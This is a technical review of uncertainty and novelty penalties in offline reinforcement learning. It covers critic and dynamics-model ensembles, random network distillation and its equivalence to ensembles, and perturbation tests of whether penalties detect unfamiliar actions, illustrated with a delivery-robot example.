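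On many datasets, MSG combines the disagreement penalty with a term like CQL's, which lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the added term can be necessary when the data come only from an expert. Critics that have never trained on a poor action in a state have little basis for judging other actions there, so their disagreement is an unreliable guide.

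### Cheaper ensembles

Sixty-four separate critics need 64 times the memory and computation of one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three designs from supervised learning that need less of both. A multi-head ensemble shares most of one network and gives each member its own output layers. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several inputs at once and relies on training to find a separate path through the network for each. A batch ensemble shares the large weight matrices, and each member rescales them. With four members on the locomotion tasks, batch ensembles did best of the three, and all three were competitive with established methods. On AntMaze, all three failed for most settings.

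Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed the batch-ensemble idea further. In each layer, member k uses the weights

W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ)

where W is the shared matrix, v_k and s_k are two short vectors that belong to the member, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The product v_k s_kᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which gives the design its name. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries and each member adds only 512. Ten members need 70,656 weights, compared with 655,360 for ten separate layers. The vectors start with random signs, which makes the members differ without a diversity term like EDAC's.

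The rest of the method resembles SAC-N. All members train on a label built from the ensemble's minimum, and the actor maximises that minimum plus a reward for randomness. An added imitation term pushes the actor to make the recorded action likely. Nguyen and colleagues report that training on expert data is highly unstable without this term, which agrees with what Ghasemipour and colleagues found on narrow datasets.

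The rank-one network averages 83.6 over 15 locomotion datasets, against 71.2 for a baseline labelled EDAC-10. The label suggests an ensemble of ten critics, whereas EDAC needs 50 on hopper. With the ensemble sizes that An and colleagues chose, EDAC averages 82.9 on the same datasets. The rank-one network therefore matches the full ensemble but does not clearly beat it, and it uses close to the computation of a single network.

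It is also fragile. On walker2d-medium-expert, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of members:

| Members | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

Nguyen and colleagues read the table as evidence that the number of members controls pessimism. This explanation is incomplete, because c_N in the formula for the minimum rises only from 1.54 for ten members to 1.74 for fifteen. SAC-N uses 20 separate critics and scores 116.7 on the same dataset without collapsing. The shared weights are a likelier cause, since an error in W affects every member at once. Nguyen and colleagues tested only locomotion tasks, so it is unknown whether their design overcomes the failure of batch ensembles on AntMaze.

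### Ensembles of dynamics models

Disagreement among dynamics models, like disagreement among critics, can serve as a penalty. A dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state (and often the reward) from the current state and action. Model-based methods first train such a model, then use it to generate transitions for training the policy. The generated sequences start from recorded states, but the policy chooses the actions, so these imagined transitions can begin with state-action pairs that the dataset lacks.

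This makes a penalty in the reward effective:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u measures the model's uncertainty.

The ideal u would be the model's true error, but computing it would require the real environment. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore describes the task as finding an upper bound on that error. *MOPO* (2020) trains several models independently, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. Its penalty is the largest spread that any of them predicts:

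u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

where Σᵢ is the covariance matrix that model i predicts. Strictly speaking this is not disagreement. Each model reports how noisy it expects the outcome to be, and a noisy outcome can be perfectly familiar. The comparison in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the ordinary variance of the ensemble followed the true prediction error most closely during an imagined run of the hopper. The more recent *MOBODY* (2025) measures disagreement directly. It trains seven models and takes the standard deviation of their predicted next states, using the state variable on which they differ most.

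*MOReL* (2020) replaces the graded penalty with a threshold. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical rule, which compares the next states that each pair of models predicts and treats (s, a) as unknown if the largest distance exceeds a set value. An unknown state-action pair sends the imagined run to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where the reward is −κ, a large negative number. A state-action pair just below the threshold receives no penalty, whereas MOPO would penalize it in proportion to its uncertainty.

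Ending the run also works without the large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops an imagined run at an unknown pair and gives a reward of zero from then on. It shows that this is equivalent to planning in a modified environment like MOReL's. A zero reward deters the policy only if continuing would have earned more than zero. If every step has a negative reward, the policy could avoid further negative rewards by reaching an unknown pair.

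Ensembles of models, like ensembles of critics, are weak on narrow data. When An and colleagues reran MOReL, it scored 60.7 on halfcheetah-medium but 8.4 on halfcheetah-expert. A model trained only on expert running has little data about other behavior, and practice inside the model does not correct its errors.

### Model-based anti-exploration without an ensemble

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, replace the ensemble with one dynamics model and a separate familiarity network. Their method, MoMo, uses a Morse neural network f, which maps a state-action pair to a vector and compares it with a fixed vector t:

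M(s, a) = exp(−λ‖f(s, a) − t‖²)

M is close to 1 for familiar pairs and approaches 0 for unfamiliar ones. The novelty penalty is −ln M = λ‖f(s, a) − t‖², which has the same form as a weighted RND error, except that t is a constant, whereas RND uses the output of a random network. Because f could easily learn to output t for every input, training moves f(s, a) towards t on recorded pairs and away from t on the same states paired with random actions.

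The penalty enters the bootstrapped value and the actor's objective, as in the method of Rezaeifar and colleagues, although imagined transitions would also allow a reward penalty. The Morse network is trained only on recorded states and extrapolates poorly to states the model generates. MoMo therefore multiplies the values of M along each imagined run and stops the run when the product falls below a threshold, 0.95 on the locomotion tasks. If every step has M = 0.99, the product is 0.951 after five steps and the run stops at the sixth. The algorithm leaves out the rest of the run, without adding a penalty or a HALT state.

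Over 12 locomotion datasets, MoMo scores a total of 876.8 without imagined runs and 970.3 with them, a rise of 10.7 per cent. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt report an average improvement of 21.5 per cent, which is the mean of the percentage gains on each dataset and includes a near doubling on hopper-random, from 9.4 to 18.3. In their table, the published scores total 528.2 for MOPO, 773.0 for MOReL, and 947.3 for MOBILE, a recent method with an ensemble of models. A single model can therefore compete with an ensemble when another network supplies the measure of novelty.

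The value penalty accounts for part of the result. Without it, MoMo's total drops to 848.8, with the largest loss on hopper-medium-replay (from 104.0 to 68.1), though the score rises slightly on two of the three random datasets. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt suggest the Morse network is hard to train on the random datasets, plausibly because its training contrasts recorded actions with random ones, and the recorded actions there are also random. They use one pair of settings for all locomotion tasks and another for all tasks with the simulated hand. They present this as an advantage over ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates can differ so much in scale that each dataset needs its own tuning.

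## What the distillation error measures

RND trains a single network on arbitrary labels, so it is less obvious than with an ensemble why its error should reveal missing data.

A trained network can be wrong about an input because the outcome is random, because the network is too simple for its task, or because it has seen too few examples nearby. The error in random network distillation (RND) comes mainly from the lack of examples. The random target network is fixed, so its labels contain no noise. If the predictor has the same architecture as the target, it can represent the target exactly, so it is not too simple. Apart from the effects of incomplete training, the error reflects how far an input lies from the data.

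### One recorded climb

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains a single climb, at 0.4 metres per second. Treat the random target as a smooth random function of speed, whose value at any one speed has mean 0 and variance 1. Its values at two speeds have a correlation k, which falls with the distance d between the speeds according to a Gaussian kernel:

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the function varies. Here it is 0.2 metres per second.

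After training, the predictor matches the target's value at the recorded speed x₁. The target's value at any other speed x then splits into two parts:

f̄(x) = k f̄(x₁) + remainder

The remainder is independent of the recorded value and has variance 1 − k². The best possible guess is therefore k f̄(x₁), and its average squared error is 1 − k².

| Speed | Distance in length-scales | k | Leftover variance |
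|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The leftover variance rises steeply at a distance of around one length-scale from the recorded data and is flat beyond about three, so a climb at 1 metre per second looks as unfamiliar as one at 2. Recording a second climb at 0.8 would reduce the value at 0.6 from 0.63 to 0.35, but recording a second one at 0.4 would change nothing, because the target's value there is already known from one noiseless label.

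Once the predictor is fully trained, its error measures how far a state-action pair is from the data and does not depend on how often each pair occurs. Before then, frequency matters because gradient descent corrects a pair recorded ten times about ten times as fast as a pair recorded once. If the pairs do not influence each other, the error on the common pair falls to about a thousandth of its starting value by the time the error on the rarer pair has halved.

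The network's structure determines the relevant distance between inputs. Two inputs are close if a training step on one changes the output for both by nearly the same amount. If the log records load in grams and speed in metres per second, a 50-gram difference in load may add more to the distance than the difference in speed between a safe climb and a fall.

### Two earlier arguments

Burda and colleagues argued informally that the error can be read as uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere. They started from a 2018 method by Osband and colleagues, in which each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. If every label is zero, the trainable network has to cancel the fixed one, which is the same problem as copying it. Each output of an RND network then corresponds to one ensemble member, and the mean squared error estimates the ensemble's variance,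 assuming that the ensemble is unbiased.

In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) compared the error with the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, which starts from a probability distribution over functions, the prior, and updates it on the data to obtain the posterior. They proved that the uncertainty estimate based on this error never falls below the posterior uncertainty and converges to zero as data accumulate.

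The single climb shows how such a bound can arise. The Bayesian algorithm's posterior variance, 1 − k², is also the smallest average squared error that any predictor can achieve from one recorded value. A neural network that copies the target may do worse, which makes the penalty more cautious, but averaged over many random targets it cannot do better. However, the bound depends on the prior. If the prior treats an unfamiliar action as nearly identical to a familiar one, the posterior uncertainty is small and the error may be small too.

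### Infinitely wide networks

A lower bound does not determine how large the error is, but Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, calculated the error exactly for networks with infinitely many units per layer.

Neural networks are easier to analyse in the limit of infinite width. A network with random weights is a random function, and as its layers widen, it approaches the kind of function in the example, whose values follow a joint normal distribution. In a wider network, each weight also has to move less to fit the data, and in the limit the network behaves like a linear model during training. The neural tangent kernel measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. In the limit, it stays fixed throughout training and is the same for every random starting point.

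These properties give a formula for the trained network. Let e₀ be the difference between the predictor and the random target before training. With one recorded input x₁, and with k as the similarity for both the random functions and the training, the difference after training is

e(x) = e₀(x) − k e₀(x₁)

Training removes the whole error at x₁ and a corresponding share of it elsewhere. The two networks start independently with variance 1 each, so e₀ has variance 2, and the variance of e(x) is

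2 − 4k² + 2k² = 2(1 − k²)

This is twice the minimum. The unknown target contributes 1 − k², and the predictor's own random start contributes the same amount again. (In a real network the random functions and the training have different kernels, which complicates the formula but leaves the factor of two.)

If two ensemble members start from independent random weights and train on the same labels, their difference also shrinks from e₀(x) to e₀(x) − k e₀(x₁). The RND error therefore has the same distribution as this difference, and its average square is twice the variance of a single member's prediction.

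Zanger and colleagues prove the general result for any number of recorded inputs and for an RND network with K outputs. Half the mean squared error,

(1/2K) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄ᵢ(x))²

has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 independently trained networks. The ensemble needs one more network because it has to estimate its own mean, while the mean of the RND error is known to be zero. Their corollary for a single output omits the factor of one half, although the proof sketch divides by two. In a novelty penalty the weight λ absorbs the constant. Someone who replaced an ensemble's variance with the RND error at the same λ would double the penalty.

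The score becomes more reliable as the number of outputs, K, increases. It follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, so its standard deviation is √(2/K) times its mean. With one output, the score for an unfamiliar action falls below a tenth of its expected value about one time in four. With 32 outputs the standard deviation is 25 per cent of the mean, and with 512 it is 6 per cent.

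The theorem equates the RND error with a variance, whereas taking the minimum over N critics subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. In the one-climb example, the variance a quarter of a length-scale from the data is 6 per cent of its maximum, but the standard deviation is 25 per cent of its maximum. If the two penalties are equally strong far from the data, the RND penalty is therefore weaker for small departures from recorded actions.

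The formula for the ensemble's variance does not include the labels, so infinitely wide networks trained on delivery rewards would disagree exactly as much on each input as networks trained on random numbers. This conflicts with the advantage An and colleagues claim for critic ensembles, that critics can agree about an unseen action when its value is predictable. Any such advantage has to come from something the infinite-width limit leaves out, such as a narrow network learning that speed makes little difference in the hall. An RND predictor cannot learn this, because its labels have nothing to do with the task.

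### A random target that gives the Bayesian posterior

The ordinary RND error matches an ensemble, but an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is not in general a Bayesian posterior, because of the two different kernels. Zanger and colleagues remove the mismatch by changing the random target. The variance of a network's random start equals the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the last layer. They construct a target whose variance equals the rest:

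f̄(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀ ψ

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to its weights, and ψ is a random vector whose last-layer entries are zero. With this choice of ψ, the predictor and the target together start with exactly the variance given by the tangent kernel, and after training the error is a random draw from the posterior recentred on zero. The factor of one half disappears because the predictor and the target each contribute part of the variance. Adding one output's error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a sample from the posterior, so a network with K outputs gives K independent samples.

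### Networks of practical size

The limit also assumes that training uses the whole dataset at every step, takes infinitely small steps and runs until the error on the data vanishes. The data must stay fixed during training, which is unrealistic for exploration but holds in offline learning.

To test the theory at finite width, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 10 random points in three dimensions and evaluated them on 5,000 others. They compared the variance of 512 separate networks with the error of one RND network with 512 outputs. As the layers widened, the average discrepancy shrank sharply, and the individual scores became more correlated and closer in scale. The Bayesian version showed the same trend. These results support the derivation, but the training set was much smaller and lower-dimensional than a dataset of a million transitions from a simulated robot.

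Networks of ordinary width also learn features, so their measure of similarity changes during training. Zanger and colleagues acknowledge that how far the equivalence survives this is an open question. The outputs probably stop being independent. In the infinite-width limit, the K outputs behave like separate networks even though they share every hidden layer. In a real network, if the shared layers represent a fast climb almost the same way as a slow one, all the outputs can have low error on the fast climb, and adding more outputs does not raise it.

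The match also requires the predictor, the random target and the ensemble to have the same architecture. The theorem therefore does not cover designs that combine state and action differently in the predictor and the target. It also does not cover comparisons with critics whose layers differ from those of the RND networks, because an action's similarity to the data can depend on the architecture.

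The most important restriction for offline reinforcement learning is that the ensemble in the theorem learns fixed labels, whereas a critic learns bootstrapped targets that contain its own estimates. Suppose the log holds a thousand trips from the hall to the foot of the ramp, and the policy then climbs at 2 metres per second. The RND error for the trip through the hall is close to zero. If each critic trains on its own targets, the critics still disagree about the value of that trip, because each has extrapolated a different value for the climb.

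### Uncertainty about long-run value

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, adapted the distillation error to cover this case. Their method, UVU, treats the random target as if it were the value function of some unknown task, and works out which reward would make it so:

r_f̄ = f̄(s, a) − γ f̄(s′, a′)

where the policy chooses a′ in s′. The predictor never learns directly from the target's outputs. It trains like a critic, on the label r_f̄ + γ f(s′, a′), and the uncertainty is again the squared difference between f and f̄. Both networks also receive a code for the policy or task, so that one model can evaluate many policies.

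Subtracting f̄(s, a) from the label shows what the predictor learns:

label − f̄(s, a) = γ [f(s′, a′) − f̄(s′, a′)]

So the error at a recorded pair is the discounted error at the next pair. In the delivery example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy chooses the fast climb, where the two networks differ by 1. After training, they differ by 0.9 for the trip through the hall and by 0.81 for the trip before it. If the policy instead chooses the recorded climb, which ends the delivery, the networks do not differ there or at either earlier step.

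Including a novelty penalty in the bootstrapped value also propagates unfamiliarity to earlier states, but the penalties are never negative, so they can only accumulate. UVU propagates a signed difference and squares it only at the end, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in a critic. It is similar in this respect to the ensembles of Ghasemipour and colleagues, which train each critic on its own target.

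Zanger and colleagues prove that the correspondence is exact for infinitely wide networks. Half the mean squared error of a UVU network with M outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 critics that each bootstrap from their own estimates. The proof assumes a fixed policy, leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic, and requires a condition on the transitions and the discount that keeps bootstrapped training from diverging. Offline training can violate that condition in practice, so it limits the learning method as well as the theory. The rewards again do not appear in the variance formula, but they can still affect the uncertainty indirectly through the policy's choice of a′.

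A small chain of states shows how UVU differs from RND. The data contain only action a, and the policies under evaluation take an unexplored action b with varying probability. An ensemble of 128 critics and one UVU model with 128 outputs both gave high uncertainty early in the chain, where a policy still had many chances to take b, and low uncertainty near the end. Training an extra value function with the RND error as its reward can approximate this pattern. That failed in the chain, as a reward penalty does offline, because no recorded transition contains b. Adding the local RND error to the extra value function's output fixed the problem, because the label for the preceding step then includes the novelty of the next action.

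The main experiment used GoToDoor, a grid world in which an agent sees four doors, receives a colour as its task and earns a reward of 1 each time it opens the door of that colour. The policy that collected the data was competent when the target door was in the south or west wall, and followed a fixed random network when it was in the north or east wall. The data therefore contain most combinations of layout and colour, but many of them only with poor behaviour. Before each episode, the agent had to reject four of the six colours and then received one of the other two as its task. All the methods except the baseline rejected the colours with the highest estimated uncertainty.

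| Method | Return, grid size 5 | Return, grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with the local error added | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU matches the ensemble of 35 with a single model, and their 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap on the largest grid. RND with the local error added is nearly as good on the small grid but falls behind as the grid grows and the paths lengthen. Plain RND does worse than random rejection, so its ranking of the tasks is misleading. This may be because the competent recordings cover more varied situations than the random ones and so look more novel.

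Each score is the return of the best policy found during training, which inflates the results of every method in the table. Zanger and colleagues also varied network width, which affected UVU's performance in much the same way as that of the ensembles and the baseline.

The experiment tested whether an agent could recognise tasks that its data did not support, but it did not use the uncertainty as a penalty while learning a policy. In preliminary trials, Zanger and colleagues found no benefit from ensemble-based pessimism on this problem, and they credit the normalisation in their networks with keeping overestimation under control. GoToDoor also has only four actions. In a continuous-control task, the actor would change throughout training, and the UVU predictor would have to follow it, just as the critic does.

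## Training the predictor and testing whether it detects unfamiliar actions

The distillation error matches an ensemble's variance exactly only for infinitely wide networks, so the match does not guarantee that a predictor of ordinary size, trained on a particular dataset, gives unfamiliar actions higher scores. Researchers therefore check this directly by comparing the scores of recorded actions with those of deliberately altered ones. RND failed this test when Rezaeifar and colleagues ran it in 2021, but passed when Nikulin and colleagues repeated it in 2023 on one of the same datasets.

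### Pretraining and freezing

Nikulin and colleagues pretrain the predictor on batches of recorded state-action pairs, then freeze it, like the random target, before training the actor and the critic. Both RND networks have four layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer and 32 outputs.

In exploration, the predictor keeps learning so that the bonus fades, but a fading penalty would be harmful offline. If the predictor also trained on the actor's choices, a fast climb that the actor often proposed would soon score as familiar, even though the log would still contain no evidence of what happens after it.

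The scale of the RND error is arbitrary, so Nikulin and colleagues divide it by the running standard deviation of the pretraining loss, which narrows the range of penalty weights worth trying. This standard deviation falls during pretraining, which gradually raises the scaled score of the recorded actions. Scaled scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same stage of the same run.

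### The perturbation test

With the predictor frozen, the test computes b(s, a) for recorded states paired with four kinds of action.

| Actions | Construction | What their scores reveal |
|---|---|---|
| recorded | the actions in the dataset | whether the predictor has fitted the data |
| uniformly random | draws from the whole range of possible actions | whether the score detects gross departures |
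| shuffled | recorded actions, reassigned to other recorded states | whether the score depends on the state as well as the action |
| noisy | recorded actions plus Gaussian noise of growing size | whether the score rises with distance from the data |

If the score works, the histogram for the recorded actions is near zero and the other histograms lie to its right, farther right for larger noise. Low scores on recorded actions matter because penalties accumulate in the critic.

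Shuffled actions are the strictest check on the pairing of state and action, because the robot really performed each one somewhere. Suppose the delivery robot crosses the hall at 1 metre per second. Shuffling can pair that speed with the foot of the ramp, where the robot has never driven so fast. A score based only on how common each speed is would rate the pair as familiar.

Rezaeifar and colleagues point out that true negative examples are hard to define, and that if they weren't, one could simply train a classifier to tell recorded actions from the rest. Some of the altered actions are familiar. A walking robot passes through similar postures many times, so a shuffled action may come from an almost identical state. Adding small noise may change an action no more than the behaviour policy's own randomness does. If the behaviour policy acted nearly at random, uniformly random actions would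 resemble the recorded ones, and a good score should not separate them. Some overlap between the histograms is therefore correct, and the test is most informative on datasets with fairly consistent behaviour.

Neither group summarized its histograms with a number, so the dispute depends on comparing them by eye. A suitable number would be the probability that a randomly chosen altered action scores higher than a randomly chosen recorded one, which is 0.5 if the two histograms coincide and 1 if every altered action scores higher than every recorded one.

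### The autoencoder penalty

Rezaeifar and colleagues found little difference between RND's scores for recorded actions and for the other three kinds on walker2d-medium, with similar results on halfcheetah-medium and hopper-medium. RND also performed poorly as a penalty in their experiments. They suggested that RND suits the setting for which Burda and colleagues designed it, with images and discrete actions, because random image-processing networks are known to extract meaningful features. A random network applied to joint angles and motor forces might not extract such features.

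They replaced it with the reconstruction error of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a pair of networks that learns to compress and rebuild actions. The encoder Φ receives a state and an action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over a code z of 12 numbers. The decoder Ψ receives a draw of z together with the state and tries to rebuild the action. The novelty penalty is the squared distance between the original action and the rebuilt one:

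b(s, a) = ‖a − Ψ(Φ(s, a))‖²

Suppose the decoder has trained only on climbs between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second. For a proposed climb at 0.4, it might return 0.41, which gives a score of 0.0001. For a climb at 2, it might return 0.6, which gives a score of 1.96. The score is in squared action units, so its size can be interpreted directly, unlike that of the RND error.

The method works only if the autoencoder cannot copy every action it receives. A walker2d action consists of six numbers, so a code of 12 is large enough to store it whole. The training objective supplies the missing restriction. It maximises

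E[ln p(a | s, z)] − η KL(q(z | s, a) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(z) is a fixed reference distribution (usually a standard normal), p(a | s, z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original action, and η is 0.5. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises codes that depart from the reference distribution, which limits how much they can reveal about the action. The networks therefore have an incentive to spend this limited capacity on the actions that occur in the data. Nothing guarantees a poor reconstruction elsewhere. If the decoder in the example extrapolated and returned 1.9 for the climb at 2, the score would be only 0.01.

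Rezaeifar and colleagues trained the autoencoder for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 pairs, about five passes through a dataset of a million transitions. Its scores were mostly higher for shuffled, random and noisy actions than for recorded ones, and they rose with the size of the noise. The researchers then combined this penalty with the actor-critic algorithm TD3.

### The repeated test

Nikulin and colleagues ran the test again on walker2d-medium. Their predictor and random target had the same four-layer architecture, and both received the state and action joined into one vector, as in the earlier experiment. For comparison, they scored the same actions by the disagreement among 25 critics trained with SAC-N, a demanding standard because SAC-N needs only 20 critics to perform well on that dataset. RND separated the recorded actions from the random and noisy ones about as well as the critics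 did.

The repeat tested random and noisy actions but left out the original's shuffled group, so it doesn't show whether the score can detect a familiar action in the wrong state. It also used only one dataset, while the original used three.

Rezaeifar et al. and Nikulin et al. agree that plain RND makes a poor penalty. When Nikulin et al. added it to SAC, the agent scored below both CQL and SAC-N on the hopper and walker2d medium datasets. Rezaeifar et al. concluded that plain RND does poorly because its score can't detect unfamiliar actions, while Nikulin et al. concluded that it does poorly because the actor has difficulty reducing the penalty.

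To explain the conflicting histograms, Nikulin and colleagues compared their implementation with the code Rezaeifar and colleagues had released. The only difference they found was that the released code gave the predictor two fewer layers than the random target.

A small predictor could produce the 2021 result. Suppose the random target's values at climbing speeds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are 0.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and the predictor can represent only straight lines. The best-fitting line has an average squared error of 0.09 on the recorded speeds. At the unrecorded speed of 0.6, the line gives 1.0. If the target's value there is 0.7, the squared error is again 0.09, so the unfamiliar speed looks no more novel than the familiar ones. A predictor flexible enough to pass through all four points would have no error on the recorded speeds, so even a small error elsewhere would stand out.

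Nikulin and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is unproven. The appendix that Rezaeifar and colleagues cite for implementation details lists settings only for the autoencoder and the agent, so the settings behind the published histograms may differ from those in the released code. The number of outputs, for example, could matter as much as the number of layers. A score based on four outputs has a standard deviation of about 70 per cent of its mean, which alone would make the histograms overlap. Rerunning the test with the smaller predictor would show whether the overlap returns, but Nikulin and colleagues report no such run.

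If the histograms overlap, the size of the errors would also help to identify the cause, once each error is divided by the variance of the random target's outputs. A predictor that is too small has a high error even on recorded actions, so both histograms would lie well above zero. One that generalises too well has a low error even on unfamiliar actions, so both would lie close to zero.

### How large the predictor should be

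Ciosek and colleagues advised making the predictor at least comparable in capacity to the random target, so that its error on the training data can fall to zero. Both they and Burda and colleagues gave the predictor extra layers. Nikulin and colleagues kept the two networks equal in capacity because they had seen that a larger predictor can sometimes match the target on unfamiliar inputs too.

| Predictor compared with the random target | Expected effect | Evidence |
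|---|---|---|
| smaller | recorded actions keep a high score | a plausible cause of the 2021 result, not tested directly |
| equal | the predictor can fit the data, and unfamiliar actions score higher | the repeated test on walker2d-medium |
| larger | the predictor can fit the data, but unfamiliar actions sometimes score low | an observation by Nikulin and colleagues, without figures |

A predictor equal in size to the target satisfies both recommendations. They may differ because Burda and colleagues worked with images, whereas Nikulin and colleagues restrict their warning to tasks in which the network receives a short list of measurements.

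Capacity alone does not explain the danger of a larger predictor, because a predictor the same size as the random target can also represent it exactly. Burda and colleagues raised the objection that a powerful enough optimiser might therefore find a predictor that copies the target on every input. If extra layers do harm, the reason must be the solution that training reaches, which can vary with the dataset and the length of training.

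Other results leave the question open. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) lists identical architectures among the common practices that can make RND scores inconsistent, but the scores are also inconsistent in its own illustration with two-dimensional inputs, where the predictor has three layers and the target two. Jeong and colleagues varied the predictor's width instead of its depth. This mainly changed how smoothly the score varied and left the separation between familiar and unfamiliar regions intact. Their trials used small artificial datasets and a different kind of random target, so they are weak evidence about the effect of removing two layers from a predictor for robot data.

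Equal size is therefore a sensible default. Zanger and colleagues also assume equal architectures when they derive the equivalence between RND and ensembles. Practitioners who use unequal sizes can repeat the perturbation test at each size, which requires pretraining one more predictor each time.

### What the test cannot establish

Testing the predictor on random noise can miss errors that an actor searching for high values would find. Suppose the predictor matches the random target well along one direction in walker2d's six-dimensional action space, so that even distant actions in that direction score low. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, and only about one noisy action in 350 lies within 26 degrees of any given direction, so the histogram would barely show the problem. The actor, however, follows the gradient of the critic's estimate minus the penalty. If the critic overestimates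 values in that direction, training can lead the actor to those actions, just as it exploits directions in which an ensemble's critics agree.

A closer test would score the actions of an actor trained without the penalty, since extrapolation error has already led that actor to favour overvalued actions. It would still miss unfamiliar actions that the predictor fails to detect and that an actor chooses only once the penalty discourages more obvious overvalued actions. The final policy's actions therefore need checking as well.

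Jeong and colleagues propose a stricter criterion than separation on average. Let ρ(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest recorded input. The criterion requires two distances, r₁ < r₂, and two score levels, ε < g, such that

b(x) ≤ ε whenever ρ(x) ≤ r₁, and b(x) ≥ g whenever ρ(x) ≥ r₂

Jeong and colleagues use a criterion that requires every poorly covered input to score higher than every well-covered one. They trained an RND predictor on points arranged in a circle. Its error was high in parts of the area outside the circle but low in the empty middle, where it overlapped with the scores of the training points. Random test inputs drawn from a wide area would mostly have fallen outside the circle and could have made the score look reliable. They treat the criterion as a diagnostic because the right distance measure and thresholds depend on the task, and in high-dimensional data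 no one can check every input.

The perturbation test also doesn't check whether the error is higher for actions recorded less often, although an action recorded once is weaker evidence than one recorded a hundred times. Yang and colleagues compared the trained RND error with the count-based bonus 1/√n, where n is the number of times a point appears in the data, on 100 random distributions of two-dimensional data. The average KL divergence between the two was 0.095, about the same as between a 50/50 split and a 29/71 split. Their variant of RND, which trains the predictor on several random targets, averaged 0.048, though the results for both methods varied widely between distributions. An RND predictor that fits every recorded pair perfectly would pass the perturbation test but fail this one, because its error would be zero on all the data.

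Even if the score separates familiar from unfamiliar actions, the actor may not be able to follow it towards the familiar ones. A histogram shows the score's values at individual actions, but the actor needs a gradient that leads back to the data. In Rezaeifar and colleagues' experiments, the average autoencoder penalty fell smoothly as the actor trained. Nikulin and colleagues' plain version of RND passed the perturbation test, but the agent that used it still scored below CQL.

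## Making the penalty one the policy can learn to reduce

To reduce the penalty, the actor has to reach a low-scoring action by gradient descent. Nikulin and colleagues traced the actor's difficulty doing this with plain RND to how the random target combines the state with the action.

### The slope of the penalty

The actor does not compare the scores of several actions. For each recorded state it proposes one action, and training shifts the proposal in the direction in which the score falls. That direction comes from the gradient of the RND error with respect to the action:

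∇ₐb = 2 (J_f − J_f̄)ᵀ (f − f̄)

Here J_f and J_f̄ are matrices of the slopes of the predictor's and the random target's outputs. The target's slopes enter the formula directly, and training never changes them. If the target's outputs vary erratically with the action, the actor can receive erratic update directions even where the score is reliably high.

The log with a single climb at 0.4 metres per second illustrates the difference. As before, the random target is a smooth random function of speed with a length-scale ℓ of 0.2, and the predictor makes the best possible guess. The networks have 32 outputs, and the score is the average of their squared errors. At a distance d from the recorded speed, the expected score is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), and its slope is (2d/ℓ²) exp(−d²/ℓ²). The actual slope varies around this value between random targets. Above the recorded speed, a positive slope leads the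 actor back towards it, because gradient descent then lowers the speed.

| Speed | Average score | Average slope | Standard deviation of the slope | Chance that the slope leads back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 0.6 | over 99% |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 1.3 | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 1.7 | about 59% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.8 | about 50% |

A climb at 1 metre per second scores about sixteen times as high as one at 0.45, so a perturbation test would easily detect it. But the slope at 1 metre per second is as likely to push the actor towards higher speeds as towards the recorded one. Adding outputs reduces the random variation in the slope but does not increase its average, which is close to zero at that speed. For the average slope to be twice its standard deviation, the networks would need about 2,700 outputs at 0.8 metres per second and about 29 million at 1.

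Real networks need not be so flat. Many use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Far from the data, the outputs of such a network continue in straight lines, and the error can keep rising. The slopes available to the actor therefore depend on the architecture.

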